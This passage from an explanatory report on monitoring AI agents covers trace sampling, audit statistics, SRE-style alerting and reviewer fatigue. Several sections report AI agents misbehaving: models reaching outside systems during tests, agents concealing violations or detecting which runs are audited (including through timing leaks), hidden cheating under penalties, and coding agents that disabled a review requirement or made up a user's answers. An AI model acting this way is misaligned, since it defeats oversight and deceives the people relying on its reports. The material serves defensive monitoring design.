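Google's system avoided a similar problem among the spans of a single trace. The collection software hashed each trace ID to a number between 0 and 1, and kept the span if the number was below the sampling rate. Spans of the same trace had the same ID even when they came from different machines, so the software kept or discarded the whole trace. A company can do this for agents by giving each job an identifier, which the software passes to sub-agents and stores with files and notes. At a 10% rate, the software would then keep all four runs of the failure 10% of the time, a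 thousand times as often as with independent sampling. The company has to decide where a job ends, though, because agents that share a memory for months can link almost every run to every other.

Another option is to start from one suspicious run and keep the runs connected to it. Hindsight can do this for web requests. In one test, Zhang and colleagues sent ten resource-intensive requests to a file system and set a trigger for long waits in its queue. The trigger fired on a lightweight request that had been stuck behind a resource-intensive one. Hindsight also collected the requests just before any that fired the trigger, so it captured all ten resource-intensive ones. Ordinary tail samplers can't easily do this because they judge each trace separately. For agents, provenance links could identify the connected runs, if the company hasn't already deleted them.

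### Finding no failures in 3,000 runs

Even if a company stores every run, its reviewers will read only a small share. Suppose they read 3,000 runs chosen at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, when a random sample of *n* runs contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

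A failure rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 bad runs in a million. If only ten runs in a million are bad, reviewers would have to read about 260,000 randomly chosen runs to be 95% confident of finding at least one, by the same calculation as for storage. Random review is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often common failures occur, but a poor way to look for very rare ones.

The 3/*n* limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The limit applies only to runs that could have been selected. A reviewer who favours short runs because they are quick to read learns very little about the long ones.

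### Deciding what to store

A better design keeps the small, searchable record for every run and samples only the bulky content. The spans in Google's system averaged 426 bytes. Even at a kilobyte each, a million agent runs with 50 spans apiece would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The full content would take up 2 terabytes if it averaged 2 megabytes a run. With the small records alone, the manufacturer could find every payment to the account ending 4471, but it couldn't read the email that caused them.

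A company that samples its agents' runs should still keep the full content of every run that includes an irreversible action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company. The gateway that handles tool calls can mark these runs. The action often comes near the end of a run, so the software has to hold each run's content from the start until it knows whether such an action took place. The company should also keep the runs that supplied the data for the action, or the record may begin with a note whose source is missing. If most of a company's runs move money, this rule will save almost no space, and the company should probably store everything.

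The company also needs a random sample of the remaining runs, because some failures involve no irreversible action, such as leaving out a warning or failing to report a problem. People also can't write rules for failures they haven't anticipated.

### Estimating the overall failure rate

Once a company reviews some kinds of run more often than others, it can no longer calculate its failure rate by dividing the failures found by the runs reviewed. It has to weight each failure by the inverse of the probability that the run was selected. A failure in a group that reviewers sampled at 1% stands for about 100 failures:

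estimated bad runs = Σ 1/*πᵢ*

Here *πᵢ* is the probability of selecting run *i*, and the sum covers the bad runs that reviewers found. Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month:

| Kind of run | Total | Share reviewed | Runs reviewed | Bad runs found | Weight | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new account | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
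| Other payment | 18,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| No payment | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 4,600 | 23 | | 302 |

The unweighted rate is 23 out of 4,600, or 0.5%, while the weighted estimate is 302 out of 100,000, or about 0.3%. Weighting also changes which group appears to have the most failures. More than half of the bad runs found were payments to new accounts, but about two-thirds of the estimated total involved no payment.

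That last figure is uncertain because it rests on only two bad runs in a sample of 800. The true number among the 80,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720. A company that needs a more precise figure can get one by reviewing more of that group the following month.

To calculate the weights, the company must store the selection probability with each run, as Google's adaptive system did, because the sampling rate may change from week to week. Every run must also have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for runs that reviewers could never have picked.

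### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 when it looked for cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. It began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It relied on AI agents to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents found the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

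The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January.

Neither a higher sampling rate nor perfect accuracy in reading the 141,000 transcripts would have caught the January run, because it wasn't among them. Anthropic had chosen the transcripts according to which tests it believed were connected to the internet, and the incidents had occurred because people were wrong about which tests were connected.

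Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

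This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no other incidents like these four, but weaker evidence about incidents of other kinds. A search that finds only about half of all cases could still find all four known ones by chance, and these four had a lot in common, since the same outside partner had built all the tests. Checking the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside would be difficult, because even if reviewers read a random 3,000 and found no incidents, the rest could still contain up to about 470,000. Planting several kinds of artificial incidents and counting how many the search finds would be more informative.

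Anthropic could repeat the search only because it had stored so much. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had kept only one run in 1,024, it would have had a 99.3% chance of keeping none of those seven. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them.

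A smaller company can reduce the same risk by checking its list of runs against outside records before reviewers start reading. Computing bills show which machines ran, and network logs show which of them connected to the internet.

### Whether random audits deter agents

Reviewing a random sample might also discourage misconduct, as tax audits are meant to. In the standard economic theory, people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it, so audits can be rare if the penalty is large enough. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents that can hide what they have done.

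In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. Concealment puts the agent at a disadvantage, for example by taking time or lowering its score. The agent picks whatever gives it the best expected result, given the odds of an audit. The provider commits in advance to choosing evaluators at random. It also writes the agent's training objective, so it can set penalties far larger than the loss of one task's reward.

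In simplified notation, the audit rate needed to deter an agent is:

*a* = (1/*S*) × max over *m* of [*G* − *C*(*m*)] / *q*(*m*)

*G* is the agent's gain from the violation, *C*(*m*) is what the agent gives up for an amount of concealment *m*, *q*(*m*) is the probability that an audit still finds the evidence, and *S* is the penalty. Suppose the gain is 10 points, the penalty is 1,000, and an audit finds an unconcealed violation 80% of the time. Auditing 1.25% of runs is then enough to deter the violation. If the agent can give up 2 points for concealment that cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the company has to audit 8%. If the same 2 points erase all the evidence, *q* is zero and no audit rate can deter the violation, however large the penalty.

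Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent can't learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can increase the penalty as far as necessary. When an agent gains more from the violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, the provider has to look for better evidence, make concealment harder or increase the agent's loss from it, or reduce the gain from the violation. It can reduce the gain by giving the agent some credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

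More auditing can also make violations harder to find. It deters some agents, but the ones that continue have more reason to hide what they do. Suppose a company raises its audit rate from 5% to 10%, and the remaining violators hide their violations so well that an audit's chance of detecting one falls from 80% to 10%. The share of violations the company catches then falls from 4% to 1%. So a company that finds fewer violations after it increases auditing can't assume that its agents are behaving better.

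Keeping secret which runs will be audited matters most when audits are rare. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to find out whether a run will be audited, and would gain 10 from a violation. If the company audits 1% of runs, the agent has a strong reason to find out, because it can then commit the violation in the other 99%. A larger penalty won't deter it, because it only commits the violation when it knows it won't be audited. In this example, the company would have to audit at least 80% of runs to make finding out unprofitable.

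The weighted estimate also fails when an agent knows about an audit in advance. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated 500 runs with a 20% audit rate and an agent that knew which runs the auditor would check. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of runs, none of which were audited. The weighted estimate of the violation rate was 0.0%, with an upper limit of 6.1%. In the worst case, the company would have to audit 95% of runs to bring the error below five percentage points. Up to a point, a larger sample also makes the false estimate look more certain.

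That simulation was a deliberately extreme case. When Zhu and colleagues tested a real model, gpt-4.1-mini, it avoided audited runs only when an injected instruction told it to look for a specific, visible audit notice. The difference in its violation rate was then about 7.5 percentage points. They didn't establish that a model would look for signs of an audit on its own, but they found that a silent audit can delay a tool's response enough for the timestamps to reveal the audit.

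The simplest protection is to choose which runs to audit after they finish, since an agent can't discover a choice that nobody has made yet. This isn't possible when the check must come before the action, as with approvals. In that case, Zhu and colleagues recommend a silent check with a new random draw for each tool call, so that signs of earlier checks don't help the agent predict the next one.

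Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped got no credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them only the credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden conclude that the conditions that failed were the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw. The grader's method was fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

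The incident also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that agents know the true odds of an audit. The benchmark's published description had led OpenAI's agents to expect a check that never took place. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another mathematical model of the incident, finds that the more credible such a check is, the stronger the agents' incentive to tamper with the evidence. If OpenAI had carried out the check and the agents could have reached the record, the tampering might have worked. Deterrence therefore also depends on keeping the record out of the agents' reach, as the experiments on cheating in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) did.

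Penalties used in training may also lead a system to hide its cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models a developer who penalises each instance of cheating that a monitor detects. On tasks the system is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest work. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating whenever hiding reduces the system's reward by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating brings more reward than honest work. If the task is impossible and both cheating and hiding take little effort, only near-certain detection prevents this. Like Gans and Holden, Hochberg finds that it is better to reward the system for reporting honestly that it can't solve the task.

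Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how strongly a real model responds to a penalty. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. Most companies also rent their models and can't change the training objective, so they can't set the large penalties that rare audits depend on. Deterrence wouldn't have helped the manufacturer anyway, because its agent had nothing to gain from paying an intruder, and the threat of an audit wouldn't have made it compare the two account numbers.

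## Deciding when to alert a person

Reviewing a sample of finished runs comes too late for some failures. If someone at the manufacturer had learned of the castings payment within minutes, the bank might have been able to stop it. But alerts interrupt people's work, and people who receive too many start to ignore them. Engineers who run large websites have faced this problem for decades. Google calls their discipline *site reliability engineering* (SRE), and Google's published rules for alerting suit some agent failures much better than others.

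### Pages, tickets and logs

SRE teams sort what their monitoring finds by how soon a person has to act. Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its SRE book, recognises three valid outputs: alerts, tickets and logs. Engineers call an urgent alert a *page*, after the pagers that once delivered it. For the manufacturer's agents, the outputs might look like this:

| Output | When to use it | Example |
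|---|---|---|
| Page | Someone must act now to stop or limit harm | An agent is sending payments to an account that isn't in the supplier database |
| Ticket | Someone must act within days | Agents are putting more invoices than usual in the wrong cost category |
| Log | Nobody needs to act | A database query failed once and then succeeded |

The chapter rejects a fourth option, an email that someone has to read to find out whether anything needs doing, because software should make that judgement. Tickets can sit unread for weeks unless a named person has to close them.

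Pages should be rare because each one interrupts someone's work or sleep. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that employees who get too many begin to skim or ignore them, even when the problem is real. It also says that every page should require thought. If reviewers at the manufacturer would always freeze a payment to an unknown account, software should freeze it without paging anyone.

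SRE teams also prefer to alert on harm to users rather than on its possible causes. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay on which that chapter is based, Ewaschuk argues that a team has to detect the harm anyway, since it can come from causes nobody has thought of. An alert on a cause then either duplicates the alert on the harm or fires when there is no harm. At the manufacturer, a check for payments to the wrong account would catch injected instructions, software bugs and mistyped numbers. A check for suspicious phrases in emails would catch only some of the injections and would probably flag many innocent emails. The suspected causes still belong in the text of the alert, where they help the reader work out what happened.

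Ewaschuk makes an exception when harm would become visible too late, as with a disk that is about to fill up. The harm from the castings payment became visible only when the supplier called, so the manufacturer has to alert on an earlier sign, the mismatch between the two account numbers. Google's chapter says that engineers should never trigger an alert because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of very narrow components. That exception covers a payment tool but not an agent's whole transcript, which is too broad.

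The limit on incidents per shift comes from the time each one takes. Google's *Being On-Call* puts the average at six hours, which includes finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report. An engineer can therefore handle two in a 12-hour shift. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly gets five per shift. Its engineers have time only to limit the immediate damage, so the causes remain and trigger more alerts.

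### Error budgets and burn rate

When failures are frequent and individually small, SRE teams set a *service level objective* instead of alerting on each failure. The objective is the share of requests that should succeed over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*. Google considers 100% the wrong target for almost everything, because users' own laptops and Wi-Fi fail more often than a service that works 99.999% of the time, so users can't tell that service from a perfect one.

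*Burn rate* is the speed at which a service uses up its budget:

burn rate = error rate / error budget

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. If 1.44% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1.44 / 0.1, or 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the share of the budget that the service spends in one hour is:

14.4 × 1/720 = 0.02, or 2%

At that rate, the budget would run out in 50 hours. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends these starting points:

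| Budget spent | Period | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket |

A simpler rule would alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reached 0.1%. According to the same chapter, a team using this rule could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. Google also recommends checking a shorter window, such as the last five minutes, so that the one-hour alert stops soon after the errors do.

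This approach suits many of the mistakes agents make. Suppose the manufacturer's agents sort 1,000 invoice lines an hour into cost categories, day and night, and accountants correct any mistakes at the end of the month. The objective allows 720 mistakes in 30 days, an average of one an hour, and the agents usually make fewer. If a new prompt raises the rate to 15 an hour, someone gets a page after about an hour. If it raises the rate to two an hour, the slower rule opens a ticket within a couple of days. But the manufacturer needs a way to count the mistakes, because the agents' tools report success even when a line is in the wrong category. To find them, software could compare each line with the purchase order.

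### One severe act

Every failure counts equally against an error budget. If the castings payment were one of the 1,000 operations in its hour, it would count as one mistake, the same as a train ticket filed under office supplies.

A separate objective for payments wouldn't solve the problem, because one failure can use up much of the error budget of a service with little traffic. In Google's example, a system receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% objective. One failed request uses 13.9% of the month's budget and triggers a page immediately, even though single requests often fail for trivial reasons. Some requests are valuable enough for a company to investigate every failure, but according to the chapter, an alert then comes too late. Software must also recognise the failure to send an alert, and the castings payment would have looked successful because it returned a success code.

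Google's engineers have since acknowledged that error budgets don't suit every kind of loss. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, they write that their products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur. These include privacy breaches and data loss, which are unacceptable even when they are rare and quickly repaired. Payments to intruders belong in the same group.

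### Precision when failures are rare

Many agent failures fit no simple rule, so companies also use monitors that judge whether each run went wrong. Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, and that agents complete 10,000 runs a day:

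| | 2% of runs are bad | One run in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 200 | 1 |
| Bad runs flagged | 180 | 0.9 |
| Good runs flagged | 490 | 500 |
| Total flagged | 670 | 501 |
| Precision | 27% | 0.2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, reviewers would have to read more than 550 flagged runs to find one bad one. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught every bad run would still have a precision of 0.2%.

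Ewaschuk considers an alert broken if it is right less than half the time. For half its alerts to be right at the same recall, the monitor could flag at most 1.8% of good runs in the first case and about 0.009%, or one in 11,000, in the second. A company should therefore estimate the base rate of bad runs before it decides what a monitor's flags can trigger.

### How often coding agents misbehave

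Some of the best evidence on base rates comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Zhang examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for *overselling*, which means giving the user a more favourable account of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a review or check without the user's permission.

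The judge, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript with detailed instructions for each behaviour. It had to state whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. Another Claude model drafted the instructions from descriptions and examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They then ran the judge on 100 random transcripts, checked cases it had marked severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. After several rounds of changes, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, reviewed each severe verdict. It had to make the best case that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

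A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or consequential. It was flagrant if it was blatant and persistent, or if it showed evidence of malicious intent. It was consequential if the agent had done something like destroy data that was hard to restore or send unreviewed code into live use. Honest mistakes didn't count as severe, and the judge had to answer no when the transcript left the matter unclear.

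| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one case of evasion, a project required another person's approval before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent removed the requirement, added its code and then restored the requirement, telling the user only "Merging now". The new code went live automatically. In a case of overselling, an agent used a faulty tool to ask the user questions, and the tool returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

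Both cases are severe by the study's definition, but they call for different alerts. The first needed a person's attention immediately, though blocking the change to the approval rule would have been better. In the second, a ticket would have been enough, because the invented decisions were on a separate branch of the project and the user soon noticed them.

These rates are less certain than they look because Zhang doesn't give the judge's recall or false-positive rate. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of good sessions as severe and caught 90% of the bad ones, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of only about 1%. The false-positive rate seems to be lower than that, because the judge gave a severe verdict for evasion to at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions. But the judge may have missed a fair number of cases, because the researchers concentrated on avoiding false positives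 and found that it had more trouble with omissions, such as a review that an agent never started.

One user also accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because their projects had explicit review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no check to evade. A company's rate might therefore be higher than 1.9% if its rules are strict, or close to zero, as Transluce found. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor in the example above would have a precision of just under 2%. A company should measure its own rate with a random sample before relying on anyone else's.

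### Setting the threshold from the number of reviews

Google derived its limit of two incidents from the hours in a shift and the hours per incident, and a company can do the same for its review queue:

reviews per day = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing / minutes per review

Suppose the company with 10,000 runs a day has three reviewers, who each spend four hours a day on reviews and need 12 minutes per run. Together they can review 60 runs a day. If they reserve ten reviews for a random sample, they have 50 left for flagged runs. When 2% of runs are bad, the monitor flags 670 a day, more than 13 times as many as they can review in those 50 slots.

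Most monitors can give each run a score instead of a simple yes or no, and the company decides how high the score must be for a flag. A higher threshold flags fewer runs. The figures below are invented, but monitors generally show this pattern:

| Threshold | Bad runs flagged (of 200) | Good runs flagged (of 9,800) | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 98 | 218 | 55% |
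| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |

Only the highest threshold produces few enough flags for reviewers to check them all. At that threshold, most flags would be worth reading, but reviewers would see only a fifth of the bad runs.

The number of flags also varies by day, so the company should set the threshold for a fairly busy day. Google recommends running a new alert in test mode for about a week, long enough to include software releases and weekly peaks. The team can then predict how much of its capacity the alert will use and decide whether to turn it on. On quiet days, reviewers can read runs just below the threshold to learn what the company is missing.

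If each review took six minutes, the same three people could read 120 runs a day. But a company shouldn't just set a shorter time limit, because hurried reviewers may miss the failure. A later section looks at how the layout of a run affects the time a reviewer needs.

### Grouping and escalating

One fault often causes many flags. If the intruder had sent similar emails about 30 invoices, reviewers might get 30 flagged payments to the account ending 4471 and spend six hours on a single case. Google aims for one alert per incident. Software can group flags by account number, prompt version or source document, which it can find through provenance links. In the SWE-chat data, grouping by user would have combined more than 40 severe evasion cases into one.

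Reviewers who read only the first run in a group can miss a second problem. The software should show how many runs the group contains and put the most serious first. It should also reopen a closed group when something important changes, such as the payee or the size of the payments.

Escalating in stages also saves reviewers' time, because checks that use few resources can cover every run, while more demanding ones cover only the runs that look suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes that read a model's activations, then moves to a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally the people who respond.

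A second stage can remove most false alarms. If another monitor reread the 670 flagged runs and also flagged 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, it would pass on 162 bad runs and about 25 good ones, raising precision from 27% to 87%. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, the second stage would reduce 501 flags a day to about 26, which three reviewers could easily read, but only 3% of those flags would be correct.

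However, the second stage lowers recall from 90% to 81%. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both are built on similar models, the same misleading text may cause both to make the same mistake, and the real gain would be smaller. The section on AI monitors covers how accurate they are in practice.

Once a case reaches people, the first reviewer needs to know whom to call and when. Google says Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, wrote a short list of criteria for its most serious incidents so that the engineer on call could easily identify them. The manufacturer's list could be just as short. If money has been sent to an unverified account, the reviewer should call the bank, then the head of finance, and read the transcript later.

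### Blocking irreversible actions

An alert can't undo a completed payment. When an action can't be reversed, the company has to step in before the tool runs. OpenAI also takes this approach, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

At the manufacturer, the gateway could hold any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier database until an employee phones the supplier. Nearly all of these holds would involve honest suppliers that had changed banks, so the rule's precision would be far below Ewaschuk's 50%. That is acceptable here because the checks take little time, less than two hours a week if suppliers changed accounts ten times a week and each call took ten minutes. Ewaschuk's standard is also meant for alerts that interrupt people, and these calls can wait until office hours because the payment is on hold.

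Holding an action for review is useful only if someone is told about it. The USENIX article describes a failure at Google in 2021, when faulty data caused an automated system to calculate far too small a share of computing resources for a critical service. The system waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene. But it sent no alert about the pending change, and when the wait ended, it made the cut and caused a significant outage. The manufacturer should therefore send each held payment to a named employee, and a payment that nobody has reviewed by the deadline should expire instead of going through.

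Blocking works only for actions the company has identified in advance. It can also stop legitimate work, and an employee who approves dozens of held payments a day may stop checking them (see the next section).

### The failures a threshold leaves out

A company that bases its threshold on reviewers' time knows it will miss failures. In the example above, it misses 160 bad runs a day, most of which the monitor would have flagged at a lower threshold. A customer harmed by one of them could reasonably ask why nobody read it. This complaint has some support from Google, which writes that relaxing the thresholds is rarely the right response to being paged once a team's alerts reflect real harm to users.

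But a lower threshold wouldn't give the reviewers more time. If they received 670 flags a day and read 50 at random, they would find about 13 bad runs, compared with 40 at the highest threshold. Google reports a similar experience with Bigtable, its internal database service. The team received so many alerts that it spent much of its time looking for the few that mattered, and it often missed problems that affected users. It temporarily relaxed its objective and turned off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Without those fixes, relaxing the alerts would only have made the faults less visible.

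The company can also add reviewers. Reading all 670 flags as well as the random sample would take 34 reviewers. With the second monitor, ten reviewers could read everything it passed on and would see 162 of the 200 bad runs. Managers can compare the cost of seven more reviewers with the harm from the runs they now miss. If both are too high, they can give the agents less to do until the failure rate falls.

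That comparison requires an estimate of what the threshold misses, which is one reason to keep reserving some reviews for a random sample. With ten random reviews a day, reviewers would find about five of the missed failures in a month, enough for a rough estimate. Failures found in other ways are useful too. Google considers reports on incidents that triggered no page especially valuable because they probably point to gaps in monitoring.

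These replies are convincing for mistakes the company can correct later, but much weaker for severe acts, where one missed case may matter more than all the others combined. The company should block the severe acts it can foresee and send any that get through straight to a person, whatever their score. Managers may also cut the number of reviewers and raise the threshold to match, since the queue will look as manageable as before. Whoever approves the threshold should also have to sign off on the estimated number of missed failures, and should not be the person who saves money by having fewer reviewers.

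## How human monitors fail under volume

Reviewers often open a bad run and fail to recognise it, particularly late in a long session, when bad runs are rare, or when most earlier alerts were false alarms. The calculations for the review queue assumed that they would recognise it. Psychologists and hospital researchers have measured these effects for decades, mostly in tasks much simpler than reading an agent's transcript. Researchers have recently begun testing people as they supervise agents.

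### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators became less accurate the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In the laboratory, he had people watch a clock-like device whose pointer moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detections had clearly dropped after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025). Psychologists call this drop the *vigilance decrement*. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

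Fewer detections can mean that people have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or that they want more evidence before they report one. *Signal detection theory* calls the first quantity *sensitivity* and the second the *criterion*. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written *d′*, from recall and the false-positive rate:

*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that a reviewer's recall falls from 80% to 60% over an afternoon. The false-positive rate then helps to show why:

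| | Recall | False-positive rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the afternoon | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Later, skipping a quarter of the runs | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object in *Beyond detection rate* that most classic studies report only the detection rate, which is the same in all three later cases. Klein and Feltmate add that a monitor who stops looking part of the time is hard to distinguish from one whose criterion and sensitivity have both changed.

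Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when one pair of experimenters attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to lower sensitivity. The pace of events may explain part of the disagreement, because the criterion seems to matter more when events are slow and sensitivity more when they are fast. But Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as a central open question.

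Reading transcripts differs from watching a clock because the account numbers stay on the page, where the reviewer can go back to them. At 12 minutes a run, the reviewer also makes only about five decisions an hour. If the findings about pace carry over, the reviewer is more likely to become reluctant to report problems, or to let their mind wander, than to lose the ability to see problems. An employee who approves tool calls as they arrive, while doing other work, is in a situation more like the radar operator's.

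### Failures that rarely occur

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial images of baggage for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the *prevalence effect*, and later experimenters have found it with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

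Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst published figures, and rarity is probably not the only cause.

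People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing here" and do it too soon, or because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, using 60 people from the general population. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

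The rate that matters to a company is the share of bad runs among those a reviewer opens, which can be very different from the base rate. In the queue described earlier, 80% of the runs above the highest threshold were bad, so a reviewer would expect to find something. Only 2% of the random sample were bad, so a team reviewing ten runs a day would see a bad one about every five working days. The rate can be lower still for held payments. If ten suppliers a week change banks and all of them are honest, an employee will have made about 500 phone calls by the end of the year without finding any fraud, and may well skip the next call or make it carelessly.

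Nobody has shown that the figures from image searches apply to transcripts. A person searching an image decides within seconds and knows roughly what the target looks like. A transcript takes minutes to read, and the failure may lie in the relation between two lines that each look normal. These differences make failures harder to find, but they don't show whether rarity raises the miss rate more or less than it does in image searches.

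### False and repeated alerts

Doctors and nurses reject most of the reminders and warnings that hospital software gives them while they work. Earlier studies put the share between 49% and 96%. People usually blame *alert fatigue*, but the term covers two explanations. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may respond less to any given alert the longer they have been seeing it.

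Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians in the data received about 1.27 million reminders (such as a prompt to offer a vaccine) and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

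For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats of the same reminder for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits a clinician had made no measurable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time.

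These results favour overload over gradual loss of response as the explanation. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found the opposite, with responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both studies measured whether clinicians responded, not whether they should have, and a doctor who keeps dismissing the same reminder may have had a good reason from the start. Ancker and colleagues also compared different clinicians, so those with many reminders may differ from the others in ways that the records don't show.

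Other hospital evidence is similar but less precise. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some nurses ignored the alarms or turned them off. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift rejected more of them and rated themselves less vigilant than those who received fewer than ten. The study examined the nurses at only one point in time. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else.

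Computer security is the closest working parallel to reviewing agents, because analysts read machine records to decide whether something bad has happened. A blog post by Changkun quotes a 2023 survey by Vectra, which sells products for handling alerts. In the survey, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, which would leave nearly 1,500 a day to look at. Vectra has an interest in large numbers, so these figures are a rough indication at best.

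An alert can also be accurate but unimportant, as when a supplier really has changed banks. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because the record doesn't show that the change is genuine. But once an employee has confirmed the new account, the software should update the supplier database so that the next invoice doesn't raise the same alert.

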